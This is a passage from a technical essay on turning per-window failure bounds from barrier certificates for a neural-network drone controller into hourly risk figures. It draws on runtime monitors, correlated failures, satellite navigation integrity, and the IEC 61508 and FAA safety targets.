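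A run-time check takes less work. At the end of each window, the drone measures its state and begins another window only if that state is in X0. The check must allow for measurement error, so if the position sensor is accurate to 5 cm, it should use X0 shrunk by 5 cm on every side. Neary and colleagues point out that a check is necessary even when the sets match, because a controller that cannot observe the full state needs a way to detect that it has arrived.

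The check does not make the drone return to X0 any more often. Its value depends on what happens when the answer is no. Suppose the drone then makes an emergency landing, which ends in a crash with probability at most 0.02 from any safe state, and somebody relaunches it from X0. The crash risk per window is now

0.01 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0106,

or 3.8 per hour instead of 14.4. The price is up to 10.8 emergency landings per hour, which few operators would accept. Most of the end-state gap has become a problem of availability.

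Being in X0 is not enough if the model is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that uses only the states the system visits to test whether the certificate's expected score does not rise, as required. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on a rise at every step. If the score changes by δ, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λδ, where λ is the bet, fixed before the step and small enough that the stake cannot go negative. The monitor raises an alarm if the stake reaches 1/a. As long as the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching that level is at most a. In a test on a robot controlled by a neural network that takes images and written instructions, combining such monitors with a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe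 runs. The monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.

That guarantee limits false alarms, not missed ones, and it applies to one episode at a time. If each ten-second window is an episode and a is 0.01, a valid certificate may still cause up to 3.6 false alarms per hour. Short episodes also make slow drift harder to detect. If the score rises by 0.001 at every step and λ is 10, the stake grows by 1% per step and needs 463 steps to reach 100, but a monitor that restarts with each window reaches only 2.7. Carrying the stake over from one window to the next would be better, provided the bets exclude the jumps in score caused by resets.

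Other monitors check the certificate more directly. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify its conditions during operation, but only over a region ahead of the current state. The monitor in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) reports a violation whenever an observed state breaks any condition, including the one for initial states. A certificate can pass either check while the drone is outside X0, so neither replaces testing the state itself.

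### Tasks that recur forever

For any p above zero, (1 − p)^n tends to zero as n grows. Chaining therefore gives no useful bound for a task that must recur forever, such as returning to a charging pad. Certificates for such tasks do exist, and they give a single bound on the risk over the whole unlimited run.

The first supermartingale certificate for a broad class of tasks on infinite runs, the ω-regular properties, appeared in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024). The class includes visiting a target infinitely often, but the certificate covers only tasks that the system performs with probability 1. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extended the idea to any required probability, using two functions together:

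- A safety function shows that the system ever leaves some region around its starting states with probability at most, say, 0.0001.
- A liveness function is never negative. It falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step outside the target, and may rise by a limited amount on the target.

The liveness function can't decrease forever, so the system must keep returning to the target as long as it stays in the region. The safety function bounds the probability that it ever leaves.

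Their worked example is a point on a line that moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1, and gets stuck permanently if it passes 100. It starts between 2 and 3 and must visit the negative half of the line infinitely often. The safety function (5/16)x − 9 bounds the probability of failure at e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Their software certified a probability of 0.9999 in 27 seconds on a laptop. But this point drifts left by half a unit per step on average and eventually stays below zero, so it resembles the drone flying away from a single wall more than one that has to keep returning to a pad. In a second version, a controller works against random pushes to the right, and the software found a controller and its certificate in 4.9 seconds. The pushes are bounded, though, so a good controller could hold the point near zero with certainty. The software handles only systems and controllers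 described by polynomials, which excludes most neural networks.

Abate and Ichtchenko show that if a system performs a recurring task forever with probability P > 0, then for any ε > 0 there is a region where the system stays forever with probability at least P − ε, and staying there ensures the task with probability 1. A proof that counts the risk once can therefore give a bound as close to the true probability as we like, but it can't remove a real risk. In one of their examples, the system falls into a dead end with probability 1/3. Any suitable region has to exclude the dead end, so the system leaves that region with probability at least 1/3.

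For a drone in a closed room with unbounded gusts, P is zero, so (1 − p)^n correctly declines towards zero, though much too fast.

Certificates of this kind are less developed for neural controllers. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, a controller's value function (its expected future reward from each state) yields a certificate for a recurring task. Reinforcement learning often estimates this function anyway. However, the result covers only tasks performed with probability 1 and requires a set that the system never leaves. The experiments use small grid worlds whose value functions can be computed exactly.

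## What changes when failures in different windows share a cause?

The chaining result requires disturbances to be independent from one window to the next, but a gale, a heavy payload or a mistake in the model can affect every window in an hour. Failures in different windows are then dependent, which greatly affects some hourly figures but doesn't change others.

### Three claims about n windows

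Suppose that, seen from the start of the hour, each of n windows has a failure probability of at most p. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The probability of at least one failure is at most np. This is the union bound, and it holds under any dependence, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.
- The probability of no failure is at least (1 − p)^n. This requires more: p must also bound each window's failure probability given that all earlier windows succeeded.
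- The expected number of failures is at most np, again under any dependence, if somebody restores the drone after each one.

A part that wears out shows why the product needs its extra condition. Suppose the part always breaks within the first 100 windows and is equally likely to break in any of them. Each window then has a failure probability of 0.01, but a drone that has survived 99 windows is certain to fail in the next one, so no drone survives all 100. The union bound, 100 × 0.01 = 1, is exact here, while 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 is not a valid lower bound on survival.

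When np is small, the union bound is only slightly looser than the product bound. For ten windows with p = 0.01, the union bound limits the risk to 0.1 and the product bound limits it to 0.096. Over a full hour, the union bound is 3.6, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Two fleets with the same average

In one fleet, every vehicle fails in each window with probability 0.01, independently of the other windows. In another, 1% of the vehicles fail in every window and the rest never fail. Both fleets average 3.6 failures per vehicle-hour if somebody restores each vehicle after a failure. The table adds two cases in between:

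| Share of vehicles at risk | Their failure probability per window | Expected failures per vehicle-hour | Chance that a given vehicle fails at least once in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.6 | 1% |

If nobody restores failed vehicles, a uniform fleet of 100 vehicles loses about 97 in the first hour, and the mixed fleet loses one.

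Strigini and Wright (2014) prove in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* that these two fleets are the extremes. Suppose a system has a fixed but unknown failure probability per demand, with mean q, and its demands are independent once that probability is known. The probability of surviving t demands then lies between (1 − q)^t and 1 − q. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality, because (1 − x)^t is a convex function of x, so its average over many vehicles is at least its value at q. An engineer who uses q in the product formula therefore never overestimates the probability of survival.

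The error can reverse a comparison between two systems. In an example from Strigini and Wright, a system whose failure probability per demand is almost certainly close to 0.0001 survives 1,000 demands with probability 0.905. Another system has a mean failure probability of 0.01, nearly all of it from a small chance that the system always fails, and it survives with probability close to 0.99. The second system is on average 100 times more likely to fail on a single demand, but almost ten times less likely to fail over the 1,000 demands.

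The owner of the mixed fleet can also identify every bad vehicle with one ten-second trial and scrap them. In the uniform fleet, all vehicles are equally risky, so a successful trial gives no information about the vehicle.

Shared causes can also increase the chance of a failure. Strigini and Wright list parallel systems, in which one component backs up another, among the cases where their pessimistic bound does not apply. Suppose each vehicle carries two controllers with the same unknown failure probability x, and crashes only if both fail in the same window. The average chance of a crash is then the mean of x². This is 0.0001 in the uniform fleet but 0.01 in the mixed fleet, where the backup does not help because it fails whenever the main controller does.

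A certificate of 0.99 for each vehicle would be false in the mixed fleet, because the bad vehicles are certain to fail. The failure probability of 0.01 in that fleet applies only to a vehicle picked at random.

### Gusts with a memory

Correlated disturbances can invalidate p itself, before anybody joins two windows. A common model of wind or sensor error, the first-order Gauss–Markov process, carries over part of the last disturbance to the next step:

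w_{k+1} = a · w_k + √(1 − a²) · σ · ξ_k, with a = e^(−Δt/τ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the disturbance, τ is its time constant, and the ξ_k are independent standard normal draws. For τ = 4 s and steps of 0.1 s, a is 0.975, so each gust closely resembles the one before it.

Suppose a gust displaces a drone without position control at each step. An engineer who assumes the gusts are independent calculates a probability of 0.01 that the drone ends a 100-step window too far from its starting point. If the gusts are equally strong but correlated, so that successive gusts mostly push the same way, the standard deviation of the total displacement is about 7.1 times as large and the probability rises to 0.72. A controller that steers against the wind would make the difference smaller, but the certificate would still rely on the false assumption that gusts are independent.

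The remedy is to add the wind to the state. The pair (x_k, w_k) has the Markov property, and the only new randomness at each step is ξ_k, which is independent of the past. The certificate becomes a function B(x, w), and its fourth condition becomes

E[B(x_{k+1}, w_{k+1}) | x_k = x, w_k = w] ≤ B(x, w) + c.

All the earlier proofs then apply unchanged, but the search for B includes an extra state variable, or more than one if the wind has several components or a longer memory.

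The reset condition also becomes stricter, since X0 now limits the wind as well as the drone's position. If X0 allows winds of up to 3σ, the wind is outside that range at 0.27% of window starts, which adds about 1 to the bound on expected failures per hour over 360 windows. Allowing up to 4σ adds only 0.023, but the certificate must then hold in stronger winds, which may raise p.

An unknown mass or a constant sensor bias is a disturbance that never changes, so the state includes it with the rule m_{k+1} = m_k. If the certificate covers every mass in a range, as Mallik and Žikelić's certificates do for unknown parameters, p holds even for the heaviest drone in that range, and the product bound applies to each drone separately. Averaging the failure probability over the masses in the fleet would still give the correct expected number of failures, but it could hide a heavy drone that fails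 in most windows.

### Confidence in a certificate covers every window at once

The certificates that Wu and colleagues build from samples hold only with confidence 1 − δ, because the samples may be unrepresentative. Engineers draw the samples once, before the first window, so they run the risk δ only once, however long the drone flies.

Suppose a valid certificate limits the failure probability to ε in each window, given the past. Either the draw was unlucky, which has probability at most δ, or the certificate is valid and the product bound applies. Therefore

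P(at least one failure in n windows) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ + nε.

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.000001, the risk over an hour is at most 0.00136. Adding δ again for every window would give 0.36, about 265 times as much. Strictly, δ + nε is a probability over the whole procedure, including data collection. Once the data have been collected, the certificate is either valid or invalid, and the operator does not know which.

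The bound on the expected number of failures is larger, at n(δ + ε), or 0.36 per hour, because the drone might fail in every window if the draw was unlucky. As with the mixed fleet, there is a small chance of very many failures. If the operator grounds the drone after its first failure, the count can't exceed one, so 0.00136 also bounds the expected number.

The risk of having a false certificate grows with the number of certificates. An engineer who draws new samples every day for a month produces 30 certificates, and the chance that at least one of them is false may be as high as 0.03. If 1,000 drones fly under one certificate, the chance that it is false is still 0.001, but a false certificate would void the guarantee for all 1,000 drones.

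Errors in the model follow the same arithmetic. If η is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that invalidates the certificate, η is added once to the risk of at least one failure, but once per window to the expected number of failures. η is hard to estimate because the confidence level covers only unlucky samples from the right distribution. If the engineers took all their samples in calm weather and the drone flies in a storm, δ does not account for the resulting error. In practice η is a judgement, and for a complicated machine it may well be larger than any of the certified figures.

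### How satellite navigation gets from an instant to an hour

Aviation engineers already convert short-term risks into hourly ones for satellite navigation. An aircraft's receiver typically estimates its position once a second and computes a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. The safety requirement, however, limits the probability of an undetected excess over an hour of flight, or over a landing approach of 150 seconds. Milner, Pervan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time in Advanced RAIM*, connect the two through a "number of effective samples", written N_ES. The risk over the whole interval is at most N_ES times the risk at one instant. (Advanced RAIM is a planned system in which the receiver checks signals from several satellite constellations against each other.)

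Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, give a simple upper limit on this number. An excess counts as dangerous only if it lasts for the whole time to alert, the time allowed for warning the crew. Any excess that long must include at least one point on a time grid with the same spacing, so adding up the risks at the grid points is enough. This gives 360 to 450 samples for an hour with alert times of 10 to 8 seconds, and 25 for a 150-second approach with a 6-second alert time. The sum is a union bound, so it holds however the errors are correlated.

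The true number may be much lower, since an error that changes slowly gives the aircraft few separate chances to exceed the limit. The number also depends on what the receiver does with a suspect satellite. *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* assumes that the receiver readmits the satellite at once and finds more than 1,700 effective samples in one case study. For a one-hour exposure, the grid argument would give a better bound than that. With a different exclusion method, Bang, Milner and Macabiau (2019), in *Sample Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, reduce the number to about 0.9. The number can fall below one because an excess that ends before the alert time does not count.

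Allowing for the extra samples requires only a slightly larger protection level. In *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs*, by Mimouni, Maliet and Antic, the protection level is K standard deviations of the position error. For a risk of one in ten million, K is 5.33 with one sample and 5.88 with 25 independent ones, an increase of 10%. The increase is small because the tails of a normal distribution fall steeply. For flights with one-hour exposure, the preliminary simulations in *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* show that accounting for the effective samples reduces the system's availability by up to about 1%.

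Mimouni and colleagues also show that for jointly normal errors with zero mean and fixed standard deviations, the chance that at least one exceeds K standard deviations in either direction is highest when the errors are independent. An older aviation standard instead treats errors as perfectly correlated within 360 seconds, so a 150-second approach counts as a single sample. If the errors were independent between alert times, the real risk would be nearly 25 times the intended one.

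The result that independence is the worst case for a navigation receiver does not carry over to the drone. In the navigation problem, the size of the error at each instant is known, and correlation affects only how often a new chance of failure arises. In a closed loop, the effects of successive gusts accumulate in the drone's position, so correlation can also make each window more dangerous.

### Why the risk is not proportional to time

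Satellite faults can last for hours, and a fault that began before the interval counts as well as one that begins during it. Let R be the rate at which a fault starts, MFD its mean duration and p_f = R · MFD the probability that it is present at a given instant. The probability that it affects an interval of length T is then at most

R · (MFD + T) = p_f · (1 + T/MFD).

As T shrinks to zero, this probability tends to p_f, not zero. For a fault with a mean duration of one hour, it is 2p_f for an hour of flight and 1.04p_f for a 150-second approach, so the approach is 24 times shorter but has just over half the risk. Blanch and colleagues note that the probability is not proportional to exposure time even when it is small, so they have to choose an exposure time, which they set at one hour, before they can assess an hourly requirement.

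The formula has the same form as γ + cN, with a fixed term for any fault already present at the start and a term that grows with time. Suppose the drone's altimeter develops a fault once in 1,000 hours on average, and each fault lasts two hours. A fault affects a given ten-second window with probability 0.0020. Multiplying by 360 gives 0.72 per hour, but the probability that a fault affects any part of the hour is only 0.001 × (2 + 1) = 0.003. The two results differ because 0.72 is the expected number of affected windows per hour, and those windows are concentrated in 0.3% of hours, with an average of 240 in each.

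Blanch and colleagues count some risks repeatedly and others once in the same bound. For faults that the receiver monitors, they multiply the risk at one instant by N_ES. For the others, they assume that the fault causes a dangerous error whenever it occurs, and add p_f(1 + T/MFD) once for the whole interval. A drone operator could split the hourly risk similarly, multiplying the certified p by the number of windows and adding the hourly probability of each long-lasting fault that the certificate doesn't cover. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of at least one failure in the hour, provided the certificate holds whenever none of those faults is present.

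The tests for the draft standard avoid the conversion by simulating whole hours. In *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems*, Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026) count each one-hour trial as a failure if an undetected excess occurs at any time in it. The noise follows a Gauss–Markov process with a time constant of 4 seconds, which they chose to be close to the worst case. Any constant biases take the most harmful signs. Verifying the target of one in ten million per hour directly would take more than 300 million trials. They reduce this to about 380,000 by simulating faults far more often than they occur in reality and correcting for this afterwards. The correction assumes that fault-free flights contribute negligible risk.

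### Software failures that come in runs

Most software reliability models also assume that successive failures are independent. In *Failure correlation in software reliability models*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) call this perhaps the most stringent restriction in those models. Control software is especially likely to violate it because its inputs are physical quantities that change little from one cycle to the next.

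*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) shows the effect in two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the inputs at each cycle were random and unrelated, the times between failures fitted a constant failure probability. When the inputs moved in small random steps, the average failure probability per cycle was almost the same, but a new failure became much less likely as time passed since the last one. All 30 defects that Bishop examined occupied connected regions of the input space. Inputs that move in small steps are still close to such a region just after leaving it and may soon re-enter it, but they are probably far away after a long run without failure.

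The speed of the inputs changes the length of the runs but not the average. If the inputs move half as fast, the software spends about twice as long both inside a defective region and between regions. Rapid input changes outside these regions bring the next failure sooner, so a drone that meets such changes mostly in emergencies is more likely to fail during one.

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, report two further causes that Strigini gave in 1996: a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, and the environment may become steadily more stressful. They model runs of failures with two parameters, the overall failure probability x and the probability r that one failure is followed by another. To keep the overall failure probability at x, the probability of a failure after a success must be (1 − r)x/(1 − x).

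For windows with x = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the model still gives 3.6 expected failures per hour. But the failures come in runs of ten on average, so the chance of at least one failure in the hour drops from 97.3% to 31%. This case lies between the two fleets, and its failures cluster in time rather than in particular vehicles.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from tests. In one example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is initially 75% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 0.00001, and wants to show that it is below 0.0001. Each success raises the guaranteed confidence if the assessor assumes the tests are independent, but a long series of successes eventually lowers it if the assessor allows for positive correlation, because the tests may all have been easy in the same way. A thousand successful windows from one calm afternoon may therefore be little better evidence than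 a few.

For a physical system, long runs of errors are often worse than isolated ones. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues point out in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that a controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of wrong outputs, so failure has to be defined over several cycles. Suppose a drone crashes only after three wrong commands in a row, and 1% of commands are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given commands are all wrong is 0.000001. If r, the probability that a wrong command is followed by another, is 0.9, that probability rises to 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. This is 8,100 times as high, although the error rate per command is still 1%.

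A certificate for the whole closed loop already covers runs of bad commands produced by the neural network, since π is part of the model, but it does not cover a camera driver that freezes and feeds the network the same image for two seconds. To include that failure, an engineer would have to add the frozen image to the state, with probabilities for freezing and recovering, just as they would have to add the wind to model correlated gusts.

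## What do safety targets per hour and per demand count?

An engineer can compare a bound on failures per window with a safety target only after converting both to the same unit. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has one scale for failures per demand and another for failures per hour. Civil aviation has its own hourly figure, with a special rule for short phases of flight such as landing.

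### Two scales in IEC 61508

The standard applies to safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each function has a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The numerical target for a level depends on the function's mode of operation. In the 2010 edition, a function in low demand mode has to act no more than once a year, and one in high demand mode has to act more often. A function in continuous mode keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, as a flight controller does.

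| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Ladkin explains in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* that the lower limits restrict what anyone may claim. The standard accepts no claim better than 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the limits were read literally, level 4 would require a function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands.

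The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, so they agree for a function that has to act about once in that time. They disagree widely for a function that acts often. With one demand a minute, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand gives 0.006 failures per hour, which is 600,000 times the upper limit for level 4 in the hourly column. Anyone who compares the certified p of a busy controller with the low-demand column will therefore greatly overrate the controller's safety.

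The hourly measure has a misleading abbreviation, PFH, which originally stood for "probability of dangerous failure per hour". The 2010 edition keeps the abbreviation but defines it as an average frequency. According to a note in the standard, this is the failure frequency averaged over a given period, and readers should not confuse it with a failure rate, which is conditional on survival.

How to calculate the hourly failure frequency depends on what happens after a failure. If other safety systems back up the function, someone can repair it and it can fail again, so the standard suggests one over the mean time between failures as an approximation. If the function is the last line of defence, its first dangerous failure may be the accident itself. The standard then starts from F(T), the probability of failing by time T, and approximates the frequency as either F(T)/T or one over the mean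 time to failure.

For the drone that can degrade, these approximations disagree. One over the mean time to failure is 24 per hour, while F(T)/T is 3.2 per hour for T = 10 seconds, 14 for 100 seconds and 1.0 for a whole hour. The problem largely disappears for systems that are good enough to have a safety integrity level. With a constant failure rate λ,

F(T)/T = (1 − e^(−λT))/T ≈ λ(1 − λT/2),

so for λ = 10⁻⁸ per hour and T = 10,000 hours, the approximation is only 0.005% too low.

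The choice of T still matters when the risk is uneven. For a certificate with the linear bound, dividing by T gives

F(T)/T ≤ γ/T + c/Δt.

The first term shrinks as T grows, so T should be the length of a real uninterrupted mission, not the horizon chosen for the proof.

IEC is preparing a third edition of the standard. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft of Part 1, keeps a table for each scale. Its scope now mentions artificial intelligence, but the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. In the draft of Part 4, IEC defines low demand, high demand and continuous modes in separate entries. IEC registered the new Part 2 for formal approval in May 2026.

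### A function can be ready and still fail

The certified p is a probability of failing one demand. Ladkin argues that it still doesn't belong in the low-demand column, because the standard defines that column's measure as average unavailability.

Unavailability is the probability that the function cannot act when a demand comes. Suppose a valve can seize unnoticed at a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a technician tests it once a year. The probability that the valve has seized rises from zero just after a test to about 0.0088 just before the next one, and averages about 0.0044, which puts the valve in level 2. Monthly tests would reduce the average to about 0.00037, which is level 3, without changing the rate at which the valve seizes.

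Ladkin compares this with a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each fail with the same probability, here called pfd. The model doesn't include time. If demands come far enough apart for the software to restart between them, the software is ready for every demand and its unavailability is zero. But it may still give the wrong answer to a demand, so pfd is above zero and can't be the same quantity as unavailability.

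Pfd and unavailability also differ if the software needs time to restart after each failure. For example, suppose pfd is 0.01, there is one demand per hour, and a restart takes 36 seconds. The software then fails about once in 100 hours and is unavailable for about 0.0001 of the time. With ten demands per hour and the same pfd, its unavailability rises to about 0.001.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a longer version of the argument, distinguishes two ways a function can fail a demand. The function can be unavailable when the demand comes, or it can start correctly and then fail because of a software error. The paper concludes that the second kind of failure contributes nothing to the standard's average.

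The standard's notes make this conclusion less clear-cut. According to one note, the average includes contributions from failures undetected since the last test and from "genuine on demand failures", which have a fixed probability per demand. According to another, tests cannot reveal failures of the second kind, so engineers have to identify them and include them in the calculation. Ladkin's reading follows the main definition, but the notes suggest a broader measure. On either reading, unavailability and the probability of failing a demand are separate quantities, and an engineer needs both.

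For a certified p, the consequence is that it covers only the second contribution. If U is the average unavailability of the sensors, computer and motors, the probability of failing a demand is at most

U + (1 − U)p ≤ U + p.

With U = 0.0044, improving p from 0.0001 to 0.000001 hardly changes the total.

Both p and pfd assume a valid starting state. Ladkin counts a run of the software as a trial only if it begins from an initialised state, much as the reset condition requires each window to begin inside X0. However, p is an upper bound for every start in X0, while pfd is a single constant that must be estimated.

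Ladkin argues that software can have a failure probability even if its response to each input is fixed, because the inputs may arrive at random. Some engineers object to any such probability, and the standard can seem to support them because it classifies all software failures as systematic, meaning that the same input always produces the same failure. Ladkin's argument also applies to a certificate for a neural controller, since π is a fixed function and all the randomness in the model comes from the disturbances.

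### The average flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), defines "average probability per flight hour" as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. Despite the name, this is a failure frequency averaged over a fleet.

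The limit depends on how bad the consequences are:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

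An "extremely improbable" event is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole life of all airplanes of the type, and its numerical limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 50,000 hours would accumulate 50 million hours, so an event at the limit would have 0.05 expected occurrences. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so 20 conditions at the limit would produce one expected accident in that fleet. The FAA accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, since data on component failures are rarely precise.

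Besides meeting the numerical target, a design must ensure that no single failure, however improbable, results in a catastrophic condition. An airplane that depended on one computer running one neural controller would break this rule even if the controller had a perfect certificate, because the computer could fail.

In this calculation, the manufacturer describes an average flight, finds the probability of the failure condition on such a flight, averages it over all the flights in the relevant period, and divides by the average flight duration. The averaging accounts for hidden failures, which can persist from one flight to the next until someone checks the item. The FAA defines an item's exposure time as the time between one moment when it is known to work and the next. "At risk" time is the period in which the effect can occur, which for a landing controller is only the landing.

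A calculation based on the average flight length can underestimate a risk that grows faster than in proportion to flight time. Suppose nine flights in ten last 3 hours and one in ten lasts 13, for a mean of 4 hours. A calculation for a 4-hour flight would miss the risk from a fluid leak that becomes critical after 6 hours. The guidance gives fluid leakage as an example of a case that needs a better model of the flight.

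### Risk in one phase of a flight

Suppose an automatic landing controller fails with probability 10⁻⁸ per landing, and each flight lasts 10 hours and ends in one landing of 10 seconds. There are at least three ways to express this per hour:

| Divide 10⁻⁸ by | Result per hour |
|---|---|
| The landing, 10 seconds | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One hour | 10⁻⁸ |
| The whole flight, 10 hours | 10⁻⁹ |

Paragraph 7.6.1.4 of the guidance rules out the last method, which would just meet the catastrophic limit. A failure condition that arises only in certain phases or operations must meet the limit under those conditions, and the manufacturer may not average the risk over the whole flight. The requirement then applies per flight, and the manufacturer converts a probability per flight into an hourly figure by dividing it by one hour. The landing controller therefore counts as 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times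 the limit.

The rule makes sense because without it, the same landing would appear safer after a longer cruise. It also avoids dividing by 10 seconds, which would make the landing appear less safe just because it is short. For flights shorter than an hour, the rule is more lenient than averaging over the flight. On a 30-minute flight, averaging would give 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the rule still gives 10⁻⁸.

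The converted figure is a probability per flight expressed as an hourly rate. Multiplying it by the fleet's flight hours would predict ten times too many landing accidents in this example. If a flight includes several windows of the same kind, their probabilities must be added before the conversion, so three approaches with the same controller would count as 3 × 10⁻⁸.

### From demands to hours

Multiplying the risk per start by the number of starts per hour, as for an unlimited guarantee, also works for demands that come at random times. Let D be the expected number of demands per hour, and suppose every demand starts inside X0 and fails with probability at most p, whatever happened before it. Then

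expected failures per hour = Σ P(demand i comes within the hour and fails) ≤ Σ p · P(demand i comes within the hour) = D · p,

where the sums run over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The inequality holds because the past already determines whether demand i comes, and its chance of failing is at most p given that past.

Ladkin similarly argues that one cannot calculate the hourly frequency from pfd without knowing how demands arrive. But the printed formula sums pfd × P(n demands) over all n, omitting a factor of n. Because these probabilities sum to 1, the formula gives pfd whether there is one demand an hour or a thousand. With the factor restored, the sum is pfd times the expected number of demands.

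If p is an average instead of a worst case, it has to be an average over demands and not over time. Suppose storms take up 10% of the time and bring 10 demands an hour, each with failure probability 0.01, while calm weather brings one an hour with failure probability 0.0001. The true frequency is

0.1 × 10 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0101 per hour.

Multiplying the average demand rate, 1.9 per hour, by the time-averaged failure probability, 0.00109, gives 0.0021, which is about five times too low.

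### Windows of random length

When one window leads to the next, the demand rate depends on how long the windows last. Call the time from the start of one window to the start of the next a cycle. Let C_i be the length of cycle i, and let F_i be 1 if the cycle contains a failure and 0 if not. Suppose that the pairs (C_i, F_i) are independent from one cycle to the next and all have the same distribution, with a mean length of m and a failure probability of p. After n cycles, the number of failures per unit of time is

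(F_1 + … + F_n)/(C_1 + … + C_n).

Dividing the top and the bottom by n turns both into averages, which tend to p and m by the law of large numbers. The long-run failure frequency is therefore

p/m.

This is a case of the renewal-reward theorem. It holds even when a cycle's length and whether a failure occurs in it depend on each other, as they do when a crash cuts a window short.

The number of cycles per hour is 3,600 divided by the mean cycle length m in seconds. If half of all cycles last 5 seconds and half last 15, then m is 10 seconds and there are 360 cycles per hour. Averaging the hourly rates for the two lengths, 720 and 240, would wrongly give 480, which is a third too many.

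The calculated frequency is a certified upper bound only if m is a lower bound on the mean cycle time. A certificate's horizon doesn't provide this, because it is an upper bound on the length of a window. If a drone with a 10-second horizon arrives after 4 seconds on average and begins the next window at once, dividing p by 10 seconds understates the frequency by a factor of 2.5. The engineer has to get a minimum cycle time from another source, such as a fixed schedule or the drone's top speed.

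Cycles usually include idle time. If a drone flies for 20 minutes, charges for 40, and fails with probability 0.0001 per flight, it has 0.0001 expected failures per clock hour but 0.0003 per flight hour. Aviation targets use flight hours, while someone living under the drone's route may care more about clock hours.

### Time outside the certified conditions

So far every demand has started in a state, and in weather, that the certificate covers. Let u be the fraction of operating time outside those conditions, and r the failure frequency there. Then

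expected failures per hour ≤ D · p + u · r,

where D counts only the demands under certified conditions.

The second term can dominate. Suppose the certified part contributes 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the system spends 0.1% of its time outside the certified conditions, where it fails once in 100 hours. The second term is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10,000 times the first. The system could spend only about three seconds a year outside the certified conditions to bring the second term down to 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same r.

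The FAA's guidance lists accepted frequencies for some operating conditions, which show how large u can be. For crosswinds above 20 knots during takeoff and landing, it gives 0.01 per flight from one source and 0.003 from another. Suppose the certificate for a landing controller assumes crosswinds of at most 20 knots, and the controller fails once in 10,000 landings in stronger ones. This adds 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of failure per flight at the lower frequency, which is 300 times the catastrophic limit, and 10⁻⁶ at the higher frequency.

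For other conditions, such as air colder than −70 °C, the FAA lists no accepted data, and a manufacturer who wants to use a probability below 1 has to justify it. If the airplane's design allows for a condition, such as landing in very poor visibility, the calculation should usually assume that the condition occurs, so leaving the condition out of the certificate doesn't remove it from the hourly figure.

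An operator can reduce u by forbidding flights in strong wind, but the wind may rise after takeoff. Covering a wider range of wind in the certificate also reduces u, but raises p. The best choice minimises the sum of the two terms, and may not be the one with the lowest p.

### From an hourly objective to a single image

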